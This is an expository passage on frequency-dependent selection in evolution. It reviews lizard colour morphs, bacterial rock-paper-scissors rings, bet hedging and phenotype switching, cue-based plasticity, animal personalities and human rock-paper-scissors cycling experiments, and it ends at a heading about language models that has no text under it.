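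Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, analysed a much longer record, covering one natural population near Los Banos, California, from 1990 to 2013, and three experimental ones. In 1999, they had stocked three other rock outcrops with the offspring of controlled crosses, so that the variant they assigned to orange made up 52% of the total on one, the blue variant 44% on another and the yellow variant 56% on the third. They then looked for the payoff matrix that best predicted each year's shares from the previous year's, using a version of the replicator equation with separate generations and random sampling error.

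| when this colour is common | does best | comes second | does worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| orange | yellow | blue | orange |
| blue | orange | yellow | blue |
| yellow | blue | orange | yellow |

The first column of results shows the expected ring. The last column was surprising because the common colour had ranked second in earlier estimates. Those estimates were based only on how many young a male sired, whereas the new ones included everything that affects how many of his sons reach adulthood. Friedman and colleagues suggest that young males of the common colour may survive less well, or that females may prefer rare males.

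Such a strong penalty for being common makes the game very stable. With average weather and population density, the estimated payoffs would bring the shares to about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. This would take at most five to eight years even from an extreme starting point, which raises the question of why the real lizards have kept cycling every four to five years.

Friedman and colleagues attribute this to changes in temperature and density, which alter the payoffs so much that the equilibrium moves from year to year, often to a point where one colour would disappear. The population keeps moving towards this shifting equilibrium. The experimental populations support this account. They started out of step with the natural one, but within ten years all four were cycling roughly together, as one would expect if they shared the same weather. Frequency dependence sets the direction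 of the cycle, and outside disturbance seems to keep it going.

All of this work attributed the three colours to three variants of one gene. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026), in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, found only two variants. They compared the genomes of 44 orange and 45 blue males and found a single region that differed consistently between the colours, next to a gene that helps to make pigments as well as several chemical messengers in the brain. All 44 orange males had two copies of one variant, O. Of the blue males, 42 had at least one copy of the other variant, B, and the three exceptions may have been recording errors.

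Yellow males had no variant of their own. Of 20 tested, 16 carried B, as blue males do. The other four were unusually small and may have been passing through a yellow phase. Adjusting for how common each kind of yellow throat is in the field, Corl and colleagues estimate that about 91% of yellow males carry B. They propose that a young male with B turns blue if he wins a territory, and otherwise turns yellow and sneaks.

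Two other findings fit this proposal. Some yellow males turn blue late in the season, usually when a territory becomes free, and the change is permanent. In 14 years of surveys, the shares of blue and yellow males also rose and fell together, while the share of orange males moved the opposite way. If the colours were three separate variants, they should all have shown weak negative correlations with one another. The trigger for the change is less certain than the genetics, and a controlled test is difficult because males do not develop their colours in captivity.

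The lizards are therefore partly polymorphic and partly flexible as individuals. An orange male's type is fixed, but a male with B can become either of the other two types.

This also affects how to read the payoffs in the table. In the replicator equation, yellow fathers have yellow sons. If many of those sons turn blue instead, yellow's share can fall after a year in which yellow males bred very well, and this would appear in the fitted matrix as a penalty for being common. The wrong genetic model could therefore explain some of the unexpected last column. The results for orange against the other two colours are more reliable, since the O and B variants are inherited.

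Flexibility also makes it easier for all three colours to survive. Corl and colleagues simulated populations of 100 lizards for 1,000 generations. With three inherited colours, at least one variant disappeared in 91% of runs. With two variants and a fixed 40% of B males turning yellow, this happened in 3% of runs. When the split between blue and yellow adjusted to the share of orange males, it never happened. In the two-variant models, yellow cannot be lost by chance as long as B survives, but there must be enough yellow males to stop orange from spreading. One version of the model also cycled every six generations, close to the roughly five-year cycle in the wild, while the three-variant model took 44 generations.

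*The roles of plasticity versus dominance in maintaining polymorphism in mating strategies* (Moulherat, Chaine and colleagues, 2017) had earlier supported the same conclusion with a simulated species that had three variants, so that many males carried two different ones. In one version, the dominant variant always determined the male's behaviour. In the other, a young male adopted whichever of his two strategies suited the current population and kept it for life. All three strategies persisted with a probability of 0.4 in the first version and 1 in the second.

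Flexibility may explain how such a ring begins. If each strategy needs its own mutation, the second one to appear either fails or replaces the first, so the ring never gets a third member. Corl and colleagues point out that a species whose males could already become blue or yellow would need only one mutation, for orange, to complete the ring.

### Bacteria that kill, resist or outgrow

Three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* can also form a ring. One makes a toxin called colicin, which kills the sensitive strain. A resistant strain survives the toxin and outgrows the producer, because making colicin slows the producer's growth. Resistance also slows growth, so the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one. Cells inherit their strain, so the mixture is held by the population. Whether it lasts depends on how the cells are arranged in space.

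Bäcker, Doekes and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial structure*, review the best-known experiment on this, from 2002. The experimenters grew the three strains in shaken flasks, on plates whose layout they preserved at each daily transfer, and on plates whose layout they scrambled. Only the resistant strain survived in the flasks and on the scrambled plates. The toxin reached sensitive cells everywhere and killed them, which left nothing that could outcompete the resistant strain, and it then outgrew the producer. On the plates with a preserved layout, all three strains were still abundant after a week, or about 66 generations. They grew in patches, and each patch spread into one neighbour while losing ground to another.

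Keeping the cells in place is not enough, however. In *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023), Kuhn, Junier and colleagues grew the three strains for two weeks in small 3D-printed chambers, where bacteria could settle on the walls while fresh medium flowed past. They first tested each strain alone and confirmed that growth rates and toxin production met the conditions for a ring in all three growth media. They still saw no clear cycles, and their data suggested that coexistence would not last.

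The outcome depended mainly on the food. Cells need amino acids to make the toxin, and in the medium richest in them, the producer made up more than 80% of the population from the first day on. In the poorest medium, it never exceeded 10%. There, fast flow washed the toxin away and favoured the sensitive strain, while slow flow favoured the resistant one.

When flow was slow, the resistant strain kept gaining on the sensitive one for several days after the producers had crashed, because the producers' toxin was still in the chamber. Payoffs then depended on an earlier state of the population as well as its current one.

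Kuhn and colleagues took samples only once a day and mixed cells from different places, so they could have missed fast or local cycles. Their simulations suggest that the toxin spread too quickly for cycles to last. Even though cells never moved in the model, the strains soon stopped coexisting if the toxin spread instantly, because it then killed sensitive cells at random and helped the resistant strain as much as the producer. If the toxin hardly spread, the producer gained too little room to grow. Lasting cycles appeared only at intermediate rates of spread. Pairwise wins that form a ring are therefore a poor guide to whether a population will cycle.

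The producer strain is a fixed type in its contest with the other two strains, but each of its cells carries a mixed strategy for releasing its toxin, colicin. A cell releases colicin by bursting, which kills it, so a lineage whose cells always burst would leave no descendants. Instead, each cell has a small chance of bursting.

### How a ring can favour restraint

A strain in such a ring may also acquire a particular growth rate. Suppose each type replaces the type it beats at some rate per encounter. If all three rates are equal, rock, paper and scissors each make up a third of the population at equilibrium. If rock starts to replace scissors twice as fast, the equilibrium shifts to 25% rock, 25% scissors and 50% paper. Rock's improvement helps paper, which beats rock, because scissors keep paper in check.

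*Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* describes how apparently weakening one species in the loop increases its population. Within a species, though, selection still favours the most competitive individuals. In a well-mixed population, for example, a faster-growing rock mutant spreads among the other rocks even though rock as a whole becomes rarer.

Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, looked for conditions in which slower growth could win. They describe restraint as a form of altruism, because restrained individuals give up resources to less restrained ones. They kept a community of the three *E. coli* strains in 192 small pools and moved some of the bacteria between pools. When migration linked only neighbouring pools, each strain formed patches several pools wide. Faster-growing patches died out sooner than slower-growing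 ones, because limited movement left a fast grower's descendants to face the strain that its growth had helped. Restraint could evolve in these conditions as a fixed trait, although its benefit depended entirely on the surrounding community of rivals.

### When a lineage has to mix to survive

In the cases so far, fixed types could sustain themselves. When conditions fluctuate, though, a lineage of one fixed type may die out where a lineage of mixers would grow. Biologists call what the mixers do bet hedging, producing varied offspring or behaviour so that some will suit whatever conditions come next.

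Suppose conditions alternate between two states each round. A cell that suits the current state leaves 2 descendants on average, and a cell that doesn't leaves 0.1. A lineage of one fixed type is multiplied by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 over two rounds, so its average growth factor per round is the geometric mean, √0.2, or about 0.45. A switching lineage, in which half the cells are of each type in every round whatever their parents were, is multiplied by (2 + 0.1)/2 = 1.05 per round. After ten rounds, 10,000 cells of the fixed type have become about 3, while 10,000 switching cells have become about 16,000.

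The ordinary average of 2 and 0.1 is also 1.05, so the switcher does no better on average in a single round. It does better in the long run because growth multiplies, so one very bad round cancels several good ones. The split does not have to be even; in this example, the lineage grows as long as each type makes up at least about a third of the offspring.

Here a population of two fixed types does worse than individuals that mix. Even if both types start out in equal numbers, each shrinks to 0.45 of its size per round on average, and both die out. Healey and colleagues use this difference as a test. Bet hedging can explain why individuals mix, but it does not generally allow fixed types to coexist. Frequency dependence can explain both. The coexistence of two fixed types in some yeast populations is therefore good evidence of frequency dependence. To rule out changing conditions as the cause,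 the researchers also repeated the competition with a steady supply of fresh sugar, and each type still did better when it was rare.

In this example, the states alternate because of something outside the population, as they did with the droughts on Daphne Major. In Hawk-Dove, feedback within the population usually leads to a mix where both fixed types earn the same. Neither type then suffers the repeated losses that make bet hedging worthwhile. Frequency dependence favours switching in a similar way only if it keeps causing severe reversals. Even then, reliably sensing the current state may work better than switching at random.

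### Bacteria that evolved a random switch

An immune system can cause reversals this severe. As the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae* multiplies in a human host, the immune system is likely to detect whichever form has become common and destroy it, and the population regrows from rare forms that escaped. *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment, published by Hubertus Beaumont and colleagues in 2009, that imposed the same pattern on another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Its colonies showed no visible switching at the start.

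The researchers began with twelve populations in still broth, all founded by an ancestor that forms smooth colonies. After three days, they spread a sample from each on a plate and discarded every smooth colony that grew, which gave the founding type a fitness of zero. They then picked a random colony of the most numerous new type to found the next population, in shaken broth. Three days later they discarded that type, picked a single colony of a new type and returned to still broth. They continued alternating in this way.

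In each of the first eight bouts, the populations adapted through a new mutation that changed how their colonies looked. In the ninth, two of the twelve lines produced cells that formed both opaque and translucent colonies. When the researchers spread either kind on a fresh plate, both kinds grew, so the cells had inherited a tendency to switch. The researchers also tested other traits and found no sign that these bacteria mutated faster in general.

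The researchers traced the history of one switching line through nine mutations, one for each change of colony type. The last mutation changed a single letter of DNA in the gene *carB*. Removing this mutation stopped the frequent switching, and adding it to the original ancestor was enough to start the switching.

Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015) worked out how a one-letter mutation could do this in *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*. The *carB* gene helps cells make pyrimidines, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA. The mutation impairs this process and lowers the level of a pyrimidine compound called UTP. Cells can use UTP to make more genetic building blocks or a sugary coat called a capsule. Cells with more UTP tend to make building blocks and stay bare, while those with less tend to make a capsule. The mutation brings the population's overall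 UTP level close to the threshold between these outcomes, so small random differences between genetically identical cells lead some to make capsules and others to stay bare. Opaque colonies consist mostly of cells with capsules, and translucent colonies mostly of cells without them.

The tipping point already existed in the ancestor, and the mutation only exposed it. Gallie and colleagues confirmed this by deleting a different gene in the ancestor's version of the same pathway, which also lowered UTP and increased the share of cells with capsules. No new machinery had to evolve, which helps explain how switching appeared so quickly.

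The mutation that caused switching also slowed growth. Rainey and colleagues report that its spread depended on earlier mutations, which had left the switcher's immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain. At the start of the experiment, the same mutation would also have caused switching, but it probably would not have spread. Whether a lineage acquires a switch can therefore depend on how previous reversals have changed it.

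Beaumont and colleagues attributed the evolution of switching to two features of their design. Excluding the common type favoured any lineage that could quickly produce a new one. A switching population already has many cells of the other form when the cull comes, so it does not have to wait for a rare mutation as a non-switching population does. The bottleneck reduced the disadvantage of switching, because each founder started a population alone and did not have to outgrow established, faster-growing rivals. The experiment did not test the two features separately, and switching evolved in only two lines.

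Eric Libby and Paul Rainey later modelled this explanation mathematically. Switchers could replace their rivals even if they started out rare and grew more slowly. This remained true when the researchers varied the switching rate, the size of the bottleneck and how strictly the common type was excluded. The particular forms a lineage switched between were of secondary importance, because a new form could be poorly suited to its surroundings and still survive by being different from whatever had just been common. Under the exclusion rule, selection can therefore favour a form just for being new, whereas in the earlier example with growth factors of 2 and 0.1, switching is favoured because each form does well in some conditions.

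A study by Freed and colleagues suggests that changing conditions may not be enough without these features. They put *Salmonella* strains through seven bouts of selection, alternating between one level of a fluorescent protein and another. They found stretches of DNA that controlled the protein erratically, but no newly evolved switchers. Rainey and colleagues say that further selection might have produced some, or that other ecological factors may be needed alongside fluctuation. Comparing the study with the *Pseudomonas* experiment does not show which explanation is right, because that experiment had not produced any switchers after seven bouts either.

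## When does reading the current state become the lasting trait?

A lineage that switches at random produces cells of the wrong form in every round. An organism that could detect current conditions and match its form to them would avoid most of that waste. The lasting trait would then be a conditional rule, and the organism's form would depend on what it had last observed. But sensing uses resources, and cues can be misleading.

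### How good a cue has to be

In the bet-hedging example, a well-matched cell leaves 2 descendants and a mismatched one leaves 0.1, so a lineage split evenly by random switching multiplies by 1.05 per round. If each cell instead has a sensor that is right with probability a, and the cells make their mistakes independently, a share a of the lineage matches the state in every round and the lineage multiplies by 0.1 + 1.9a. At 90% accuracy this is 1.81, and random switching would do as well only if the sensor reduced the number of offspring by about 42%. At 60% accuracy it is 1.24, and a reduction of about 15% would be enough.

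Mistakes do far more damage when all the cells make them together, as when a warm spell in winter misleads the whole lineage. Suppose every cell follows a shared cue that is right 60% of the time. Over ten rounds, six right and four wrong, following the cue multiplies the lineage by 2⁶ × 0.1⁴ = 0.0064, while random switching multiplies it by 1.6. Following a shared cue every time beats random switching only if the cue is right at least 79% of the time.

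A lineage can still benefit from a weak cue if only some of its cells follow it. If 61% of cells adopt the form that the cue favours and the rest adopt the other, the lineage multiplies by 1.26 when the cue is right and by 0.84 when it is wrong. Over the same ten rounds, it roughly doubles. The best trait here combines two of the candidates, as a mixture whose probabilities shift with the cue. For a cue that is right 90% of the time, the best split is about 94% to 6%.

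*Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits of information a population's make-up carries about its environment. It compares the population's growth with that of one that has the same average mixture but doesn't vary it with the environment. In the paper's symmetric model, a population in which 60% of individuals match the environment on average gets 20% of the largest possible gain in growth with 0.03 bits. With 90% matched, it gets 80% of the gain, but needs 0.53 bits. The first small amount of information therefore adds the most growth per bit, and improving an already good sensor may not be worthwhile.

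Some of this matching happens without any individual sensing the environment. When members of a population switch forms at random, those in the form that suits the environment multiply faster. If conditions last long enough, most of the population ends up in that form, so its makeup carries information about the environment.

### How fast conditions can change

A cue about the present is useful only if it helps to predict conditions when the response takes effect. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) proves that sensing brings no gain if successive environments are independent. In its example with two environments, every organism should adopt the form that suits the current environment if the chance of a change before the next step is at most 2/7. At 1/2, the cue is worthless. At 5/7 or more, every organism should adopt the form that suits the other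 environment, because the environment will probably have changed. Sensing can therefore help even when change is rapid, if the change is predictable and organisms can respond in time.

Very slow change can also make sensing a poor investment. Suppose the form that suits current conditions outgrows the other by Δ per hour, and conditions change every τ hours on average. A lineage that switches at random at a low rate h loses growth in two ways. It keeps sending cells into the wrong form, which lowers its growth rate by h. After each change, it also has to regrow from a small share of cells. About h/Δ of them already had the right form, and roughly as many again switch to it soon afterwards, so the regrowth sets the lineage back by ln(Δ/2h) on a logarithmic scale. The total loss per hour is:

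h + (1/τ) ln(Δ/2h)

This is smallest when h = 1/τ, so the best switching rate equals the rate at which conditions change. A random switcher that evolved this rate would have acquired a lasting record of how often conditions change, but it would still be unable to detect when they had changed.

With h = 1/τ, the loss is [1 + ln(Δτ/2)]/τ per hour. A perfect, instant sensor avoids this loss but also lowers growth, so it is worth having only if it lowers growth by less than the loss it avoids. With Δ = 1, the loss from random switching is 0.26 per hour if conditions change every 10 hours, 0.049 if they change every 100 hours and 0.007 if they change every 1,000. A sensor that lowered growth by 0.02 per hour would be worth having in the first two cases but not in the third.

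Bacteria that use quorum sensing, in which cells release a chemical signal and respond to its concentration, carry this kind of ongoing burden. In the model of *Stochasticity and Environmental Switching Shape Quorum Sensing Evolution in Bacterial Populations* (2026), the system burdens cells in every generation but helps them only when the environment it responds to occurs. If that environment is rare, selection keeps the system at a low level without eliminating it. The model also suggests that quorum sensing can compensate for unreliable sensors. A single cell often cannot tell whether the benefits of changing form outweigh the burden, but the shared signal lets the cells decide collectively.

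In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change*, Botero, Weissing and colleagues (2015) simulated competition among several responses to a changing temperature. Each individual inherited a baseline level of insulation and genes that determined whether it adjusted that level in response to a cue, and if so, whether it did this once early in life or repeatedly. Individuals could also inherit two alternative responses and a probability of developing each. The researchers varied the reliability of the cue and the length of the temperature cycle, and ran 100 simulations for each combination.

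When the cue was reliable and the temperature changed quickly, individuals evolved to adjust throughout life. With somewhat slower change, they adjusted only during development. When the cue was unreliable, they evolved either a compromise level of insulation or a random mixture of heavy and light if change was fast, and the population followed the temperature through new mutations if change was slow. Whether individuals could anticipate the temperature mattered much more than whether it varied at random or in a regular cycle.

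*Evolution of anticipatory effects mediated by epigenetic changes* gives rough values for these boundaries. In its simulations, where adjusting carried a small penalty, some form of adjustment consistently evolved if the cue's predictability was at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a cycle lasted fewer than 100 generations. Adjustment throughout life required a cycle of about 10 generations or fewer.

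An evolved response can become harmful when conditions change. When Botero and colleagues changed the cue's reliability or the speed of the cycle, populations usually survived if the same kind of response still worked. They were much more likely to die out if they needed a different kind, partly because replacing an inherited response took many genetic changes while the population was already collapsing.

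### Soapberry bugs that read the sex ratio

A male soapberry bug can guard a female after mating, which keeps rivals away but takes time he could use to find another mate. His best choice depends on the state of the population, specifically its ratio of males to females. Fawcett and Frankenhuis (2015), in *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development*, describe Carroll and Corneli's comparison of bugs from Oklahoma and Florida. In Oklahoma, the climate makes the sex ratio vary unpredictably between generations, and males adjust their guarding to the ratio they have experienced. In Florida, the ratio is more stable and males do a fixed amount of guarding.

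The researchers also exposed Florida males to varied sex ratios in the laboratory. The males still did not adjust, so they lacked the conditional rule.

Uncertainty can favour a conditional rule even when the environment stays the same. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* models individuals who start life not knowing which environment they are in and gradually develop a form to suit it. Some begin developing the wrong form, so selection can favour the ability to reverse that development.

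### Prey that evolved with predators

In these cases the environment does not adapt to the organisms that respond to it. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) studied prey whose predators were also evolving. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with mutations and compete for food on a grid. Each program's genome is a list of instructions for actions such as moving, turning, eating and looking ahead. Programs that gather food quickly reproduce sooner, and the researchers do not choose which ones survive.

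Every run began with nine identical prey that moved at random and used no information from their surroundings. In one treatment, mutations could add an attack instruction, and any organism that made a kill became a predator. The other treatment had no predators. Each treatment had 30 runs, each lasting about 19,500 prey generations.

The researchers measured what they called behavioural intelligence as the proportion of executed instructions that used sensor information. It reached 0.094 in prey that evolved with predators and 0.050 in prey that evolved without them. Making the landscape more complicated by adding barriers to the grid had no detectable effect.

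Prey that evolved with predators also tried more behaviours. Wagner and colleagues recorded each population's average numbers of moves and turns every 1,000 time steps and added up the distances between successive points. The median total was 11,222 steps with predators and 6,399 without. Twenty-seven of the 30 prey populations with predators settled into a pattern of frequent movement that prey without predators never reached.

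In an arms race, each side develops more and more of the same trait, as when thicker shells select for stronger claws. Wagner and colleagues call what they saw a strategy chase, in which populations move between strategies of similar complexity that differ in what the animal does. Over the whole run, the rate of successful attacks fell by about a third. It kept falling during a period when the prey's use of sensory information barely changed, so the prey must have been finding better ways to act on the same amount of information. Nor did they simply flee further and further. Removing the predators reduced prey movement by about 15% early in evolution and 21% at the end, and the gap between those two figures is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. There was also some escalation, since prey with predators ended up using more information than prey without them.

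The measure of intelligence counts how often information affects an action, but not how sensible the action is. In Wagner and colleagues' example, a grey moth that prefers to perch on grey trees is safer than one that prefers black trees, but both use the same amount of information. The measure also doesn't cover planning or learning within a lifetime.

Two further tests show that the prey had acquired something useful besides the ability to escape. In the first, the researchers altered the prey's sensors to stop them from seeing food, then tested the prey without predators. At the end of evolution, this lowered fitness by 9.8% in prey that had evolved with predators, but by only 0.6% in prey that had evolved without them. Both groups needed to eat, but the first had come to rely on sight to find food.

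In the second test, each prey population that had evolved with predators competed for food against all 30 that had evolved without them. Predators were again absent, as they had been while the second group evolved. Even so, the populations that had evolved with predators ended as the majority in a median of 23.5 of their 30 contests, compared with 7 for the others. Their advantage was even greater when food grew back at a quarter of the usual rate.

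Wagner and colleagues think that evolution reused parts of the programs for sensing and fleeing predators in programs for sensing and fetching food. If so, responding to information is a general skill that outlasts any particular way of escaping. But the experiment compared evolving predators with no predators, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the predators' changing strategies and how much from the danger itself. Runs with predators that could not evolve would help to separate the two.

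### When too many individuals respond

Sensing can also become less valuable as it spreads, because individuals that respond to the same opportunity compete for it. Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing (2008), in *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities*, modelled this with a choice between two feeding patches. The environment has two equally likely states. In the first, patch A holds 0.8 units of food per member of the population and patch B 0.2. In the second, A holds 0.3 and B 0.7. Animals in the same patch share its food equally. Responsive animals learn the state, which reduces their payoff by 0.2, while unresponsive ones choose A with the same probability in both states.

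If nobody responds, the best an unresponsive animal can do is choose A 55% of the time, which earns it an average of 1. A single responsive animal would go to A in the first state and earn 0.8/0.55 = 1.45, and to B in the second and earn 0.7/0.45 = 1.56. Its average of about 1.5 is 0.5 more than the others get, well above the cost of 0.2. As more animals respond, they crowd into the better patch and the benefit shrinks:

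| share of responsive animals | benefit of responding | benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| 20% | 0.32 | +0.12 |
| 32% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.20 |

When 50% of the animals are responsive, their movement makes the two patches equally good in both states, so knowing the state has no benefit. Responsiveness is therefore itself a trait that is rewarded when rare and penalised when common. Simulated populations of 5,000 settled at the predicted 32% whether they started with responsive or unresponsive animals. In general, both types persist if the drawback of responding is smaller than its benefit when nobody else responds but larger than its benefit when everybody does.

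Every animal ends up slightly worse off here as responsiveness spreads. The population always eats all the food, so responding changes who gets it without producing any more. Before anyone responds, each animal gets an average of 1. At equilibrium, 32% of the animals are responsive and each loses 0.2 by responding, which lowers the average to 0.936 for responsive and unresponsive animals alike.

The same thing can happen when animals respond to the population itself. In the Hawk-Dove game, hawks and doves get the same payoff when animals play hawk half the time. Suppose 20% of the animals learn how common playing hawk is and choose the action with the higher payoff, while the rest are fixed hawks and doves. If fixed hawks make up 40% of the population, the learners bring the overall share of hawk play to 50% by playing hawk in half of their contests. They can keep it there as long as fixed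 hawks make up between 30% and 50% of the population.

As long as learners offset the swings in the number of fixed hawks, every action earns 0.5. Learning reduces a learner's net return below 0.5, so learners do worse than animals that never learn. Learning by some animals therefore removes the incentive for others to learn. If learners became too rare to offset the usual swings, learning would become worthwhile again. Larger or more frequent disturbances should therefore support more learners.

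### Which individuals respond

Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025), in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, ask how many animals need to respond when information costs almost nothing. In their model, one food source always holds 1 unit per member of the population, while the other holds either a low amount, λ, or a high amount, η. In a large population, the equilibrium shares are:

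always at the steady source = 1/(1 + η)

always at the variable source = λ/(1 + λ)

responsive = (η − λ)/[(1 + η)(1 + λ)]

With λ = 0.5 and η = 2, each share is one third. When food is scarce at the variable source, the responsive third joins the animals at the steady one, and everyone gets 1.5 units. When it is plentiful, the responsive third goes to the variable source, and everyone gets 3. The equilibrium shares do not depend on how often food is plentiful at the variable source.

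In this model, less reliable information makes more animals responsive, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that selection favours ignoring poor cues. If each animal misreads the state with probability ε, the share of responsive animals is divided by 1 − 2ε. An error rate of 10% raises that share from 33% to about 42%, because some responsive animals go to the wrong source and others must make up for them. This result assumes that information takes almost no effort to obtain and that animals make mistakes independently. Cavailles and colleagues did not work out what happens when every animal receives the same misleading cue.

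As with hawks and doves, these shares could come from fixed types or from individuals who mix, but small individual differences can favour fixed types. For example, a bird that nests slightly closer to one food source may always do best by going there. Cavailles and colleagues show that if every animal has a slight preference like this, almost all of them have a single best strategy, and the overall shares barely change. They suggest this could explain why measured differences in animals' bodies and condition account for only 3–8% of differences in personality, since the differences that matter may be too small to detect.

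Another explanation from Wolf and colleagues is that responding gets easier with practice. They added a second stage to their model, in which the animals played a Hawk-Dove game for a prize of varying value. The loss of fitness from responding in this stage was smaller for animals that had responded in the first. Even a very small reduction in this loss was enough to make the same animals respond in both stages. Dingemanse and Wolf (2010), in *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, describe this as a positive feedback between an animal's experience and its behaviour, which can turn a small initial difference into a lasting one.

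An animal can then have a stable personality even though its actions keep changing. Animals do differ in how responsive they are. Wolf and colleagues cite experiments in which some mice and rats quickly formed a routine in a maze and did badly when the maze changed, while others formed no routine and coped better. The experiments did not vary the proportion of responsive animals in a group, so they do not show that frequency dependence maintains both types.

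An animal that varies its behaviour is not necessarily responsive. In the patch model, unresponsive animals evolve to choose A about 58% of the time, so they also move between patches, but only responsive animals follow the food. If moving itself reduces fitness, the difference is easier to see, because an unresponsive animal gains nothing by changing patches and should stay in one. The population may then contain animals that always choose A, animals that always choose B and animals that follow the food. *Perceptual rationality* reports similar variety among simulated decision-makers who evolve different ways of perceiving payoffs and using social information. Some always make the same choice, some respond to their social context and some choose at random, and no type displaces the others.

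## What do people and language models carry from round to round of rock-paper-scissors?

Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often may be choosing at random, as the equilibrium requires, or reacting to every result. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) tested which fits people better. They divided 360 students at Zhejiang University in China into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group. Each player then saw both choices in their own pair and what they had earned, but nothing about the rest of the group.

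A draw was worth 1 point and a loss earned nothing. A win was worth 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points, depending on the group. Under the replicator equation, equal shares of rock, paper and scissors are unstable when a win is worth 1.1 points, neutral at 2 and stable above that.

The researchers left out one group at the lowest payoff level, whose players rarely changed their action. The other 354 players chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, and these figures were almost the same at every payoff level. On these numbers alone, the students seem to have played the equilibrium.

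Groups tended to drift from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to scissors and back to rock. To measure this, the researchers plotted each group's six choices as a point in a triangle and added up the angles the point turned around the centre. Under random play, the point would turn equally often in both directions.

| points for a win | turns per round | first 150 rounds | last 150 rounds | turns predicted by the response rule |
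|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| 9 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.023 | 0.017 |

At these speeds, a full turn takes about 32 to 56 rounds. The cycling was slightly faster in the second half at every payoff level, so it showed no sign of fading, even where the replicator equation predicts that play should settle. It was also noisy, with 48 of the 59 groups turning in the expected direction overall and 11 turning the other way.

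### A rule based on the last result

The last column of the table comes from a conditional rule. After each round, a player repeats their action, switches to the action that beats it, or switches to the action it beats. The probability of each response depends only on whether the player just won, drew or lost. The students were most likely to repeat an action after a win. When a win was worth at least 2 points, their most common response to a loss was to switch to the action that would have beaten their opponent, such as switching to scissors after losing to paper with rock.

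The cycling arises mainly because winners repeat their action more often than losers. Suppose players repeat with probability 0.5 after a win, 1/3 after a draw and 0.3 after a loss, and otherwise switch to each of the other two actions equally often. In a large group with 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, paper players win 40% of the time and lose 30%, while scissors players win 30% and lose 40%. So 39% of paper players repeat their action, but only 37% of scissors players do. With switches included, the next round has about 33.5% rock, 33.7% paper and 32.8% scissors, so paper leads slightly. In a group of six, chance keeps creating new imbalances, and the rule tends to turn them all in the same direction.

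Zhijian Wang and colleagues measured the students' response probabilities and calculated how fast groups following those probabilities would cycle. They did not adjust the probabilities to match the observed cycling, although both measurements came from the same sessions. They also tried a model in which players reacted only to their own previous action and ignored the result. It predicted almost no cycling, between −0.008 and 0.005 turns per round.

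Overall choice shares cannot distinguish this rule from equilibrium play. The rule depends on wins and losses and treats all three actions alike, so each action makes up a third of choices in the long run. To detect the rule, an observer has to sort choices by the previous round's result. A random player repeats an action a third of the time after any result, whereas these students repeated more often after winning.

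The rule can also earn more than random play. A pair that draws earns 2 points, and a pair with a winner earns whatever a win pays. When a win pays more than 2, the group earns more than it would from random play if fewer than a third of its pairs draw. Average earnings were slightly above the random-play level at all five payoff levels. A computer search found response rules that would earn about 10% more than random play when wins paid a lot, but rules picked at random earned slightly less than random play on average. The gain depends on everyone following a suitable rule, and an opponent who knew someone's response probabilities could exploit them.

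### Do people cycle when everyone moves at once?

*Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) found clear cycles when people could change their actions at any time. Each player in a group of eight played against the group's average choice, and a coloured map on the screen showed which actions or mixtures would currently earn most. The study used three games, one stable in theory and two unstable, all with an equilibrium of 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors.

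In continuous time, groups cycled in all three games, and they cycled in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed which action beat which. In the stable game, the cycles usually shrank over successive three-minute periods but did not disappear. The researchers suggest that people may adjust in steps too large for the cycles to die out, much as discrete updates push learning algorithms away from equilibrium. Cycles were larger in the unstable games, where average play was closer to the average of the Shapley triangle than to equilibrium.

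The disagreement is about discrete time, in which everyone chooses at once. Cason and colleagues, who divided each three-minute period into 20 rounds, found significant cycles in the unstable game but not in the stable one. Zhijian Wang and colleagues found them in both kinds of game.

Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, traced part of the disagreement to how the earlier researchers counted cycles. They corrected two errors in the counting program and still found no significant cycles around the equilibrium of the stable game. They did find some around other points, which they described as close to the players' average. This evidence is weak, partly because they found the points by searching all possible mixtures, which makes a significant result more likely by chance. When players had to choose a single action, the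 count was only 4.1 crossings per period in the expected direction, against 3.3 in the other. The point chosen for that count also had 40% paper, although the players averaged 32%.

The length of the experiments may matter more. At the speeds Zhijian Wang and colleagues measured, 20 rounds would cover only about a third to three fifths of a full cycle. Their groups played 300 rounds without a break, with about twelve groups at each payoff level, compared with six groups in each of Cason and colleagues' conditions. A slow, noisy cycle could easily go unnoticed in the smaller experiment.

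### People and language models against the same bots

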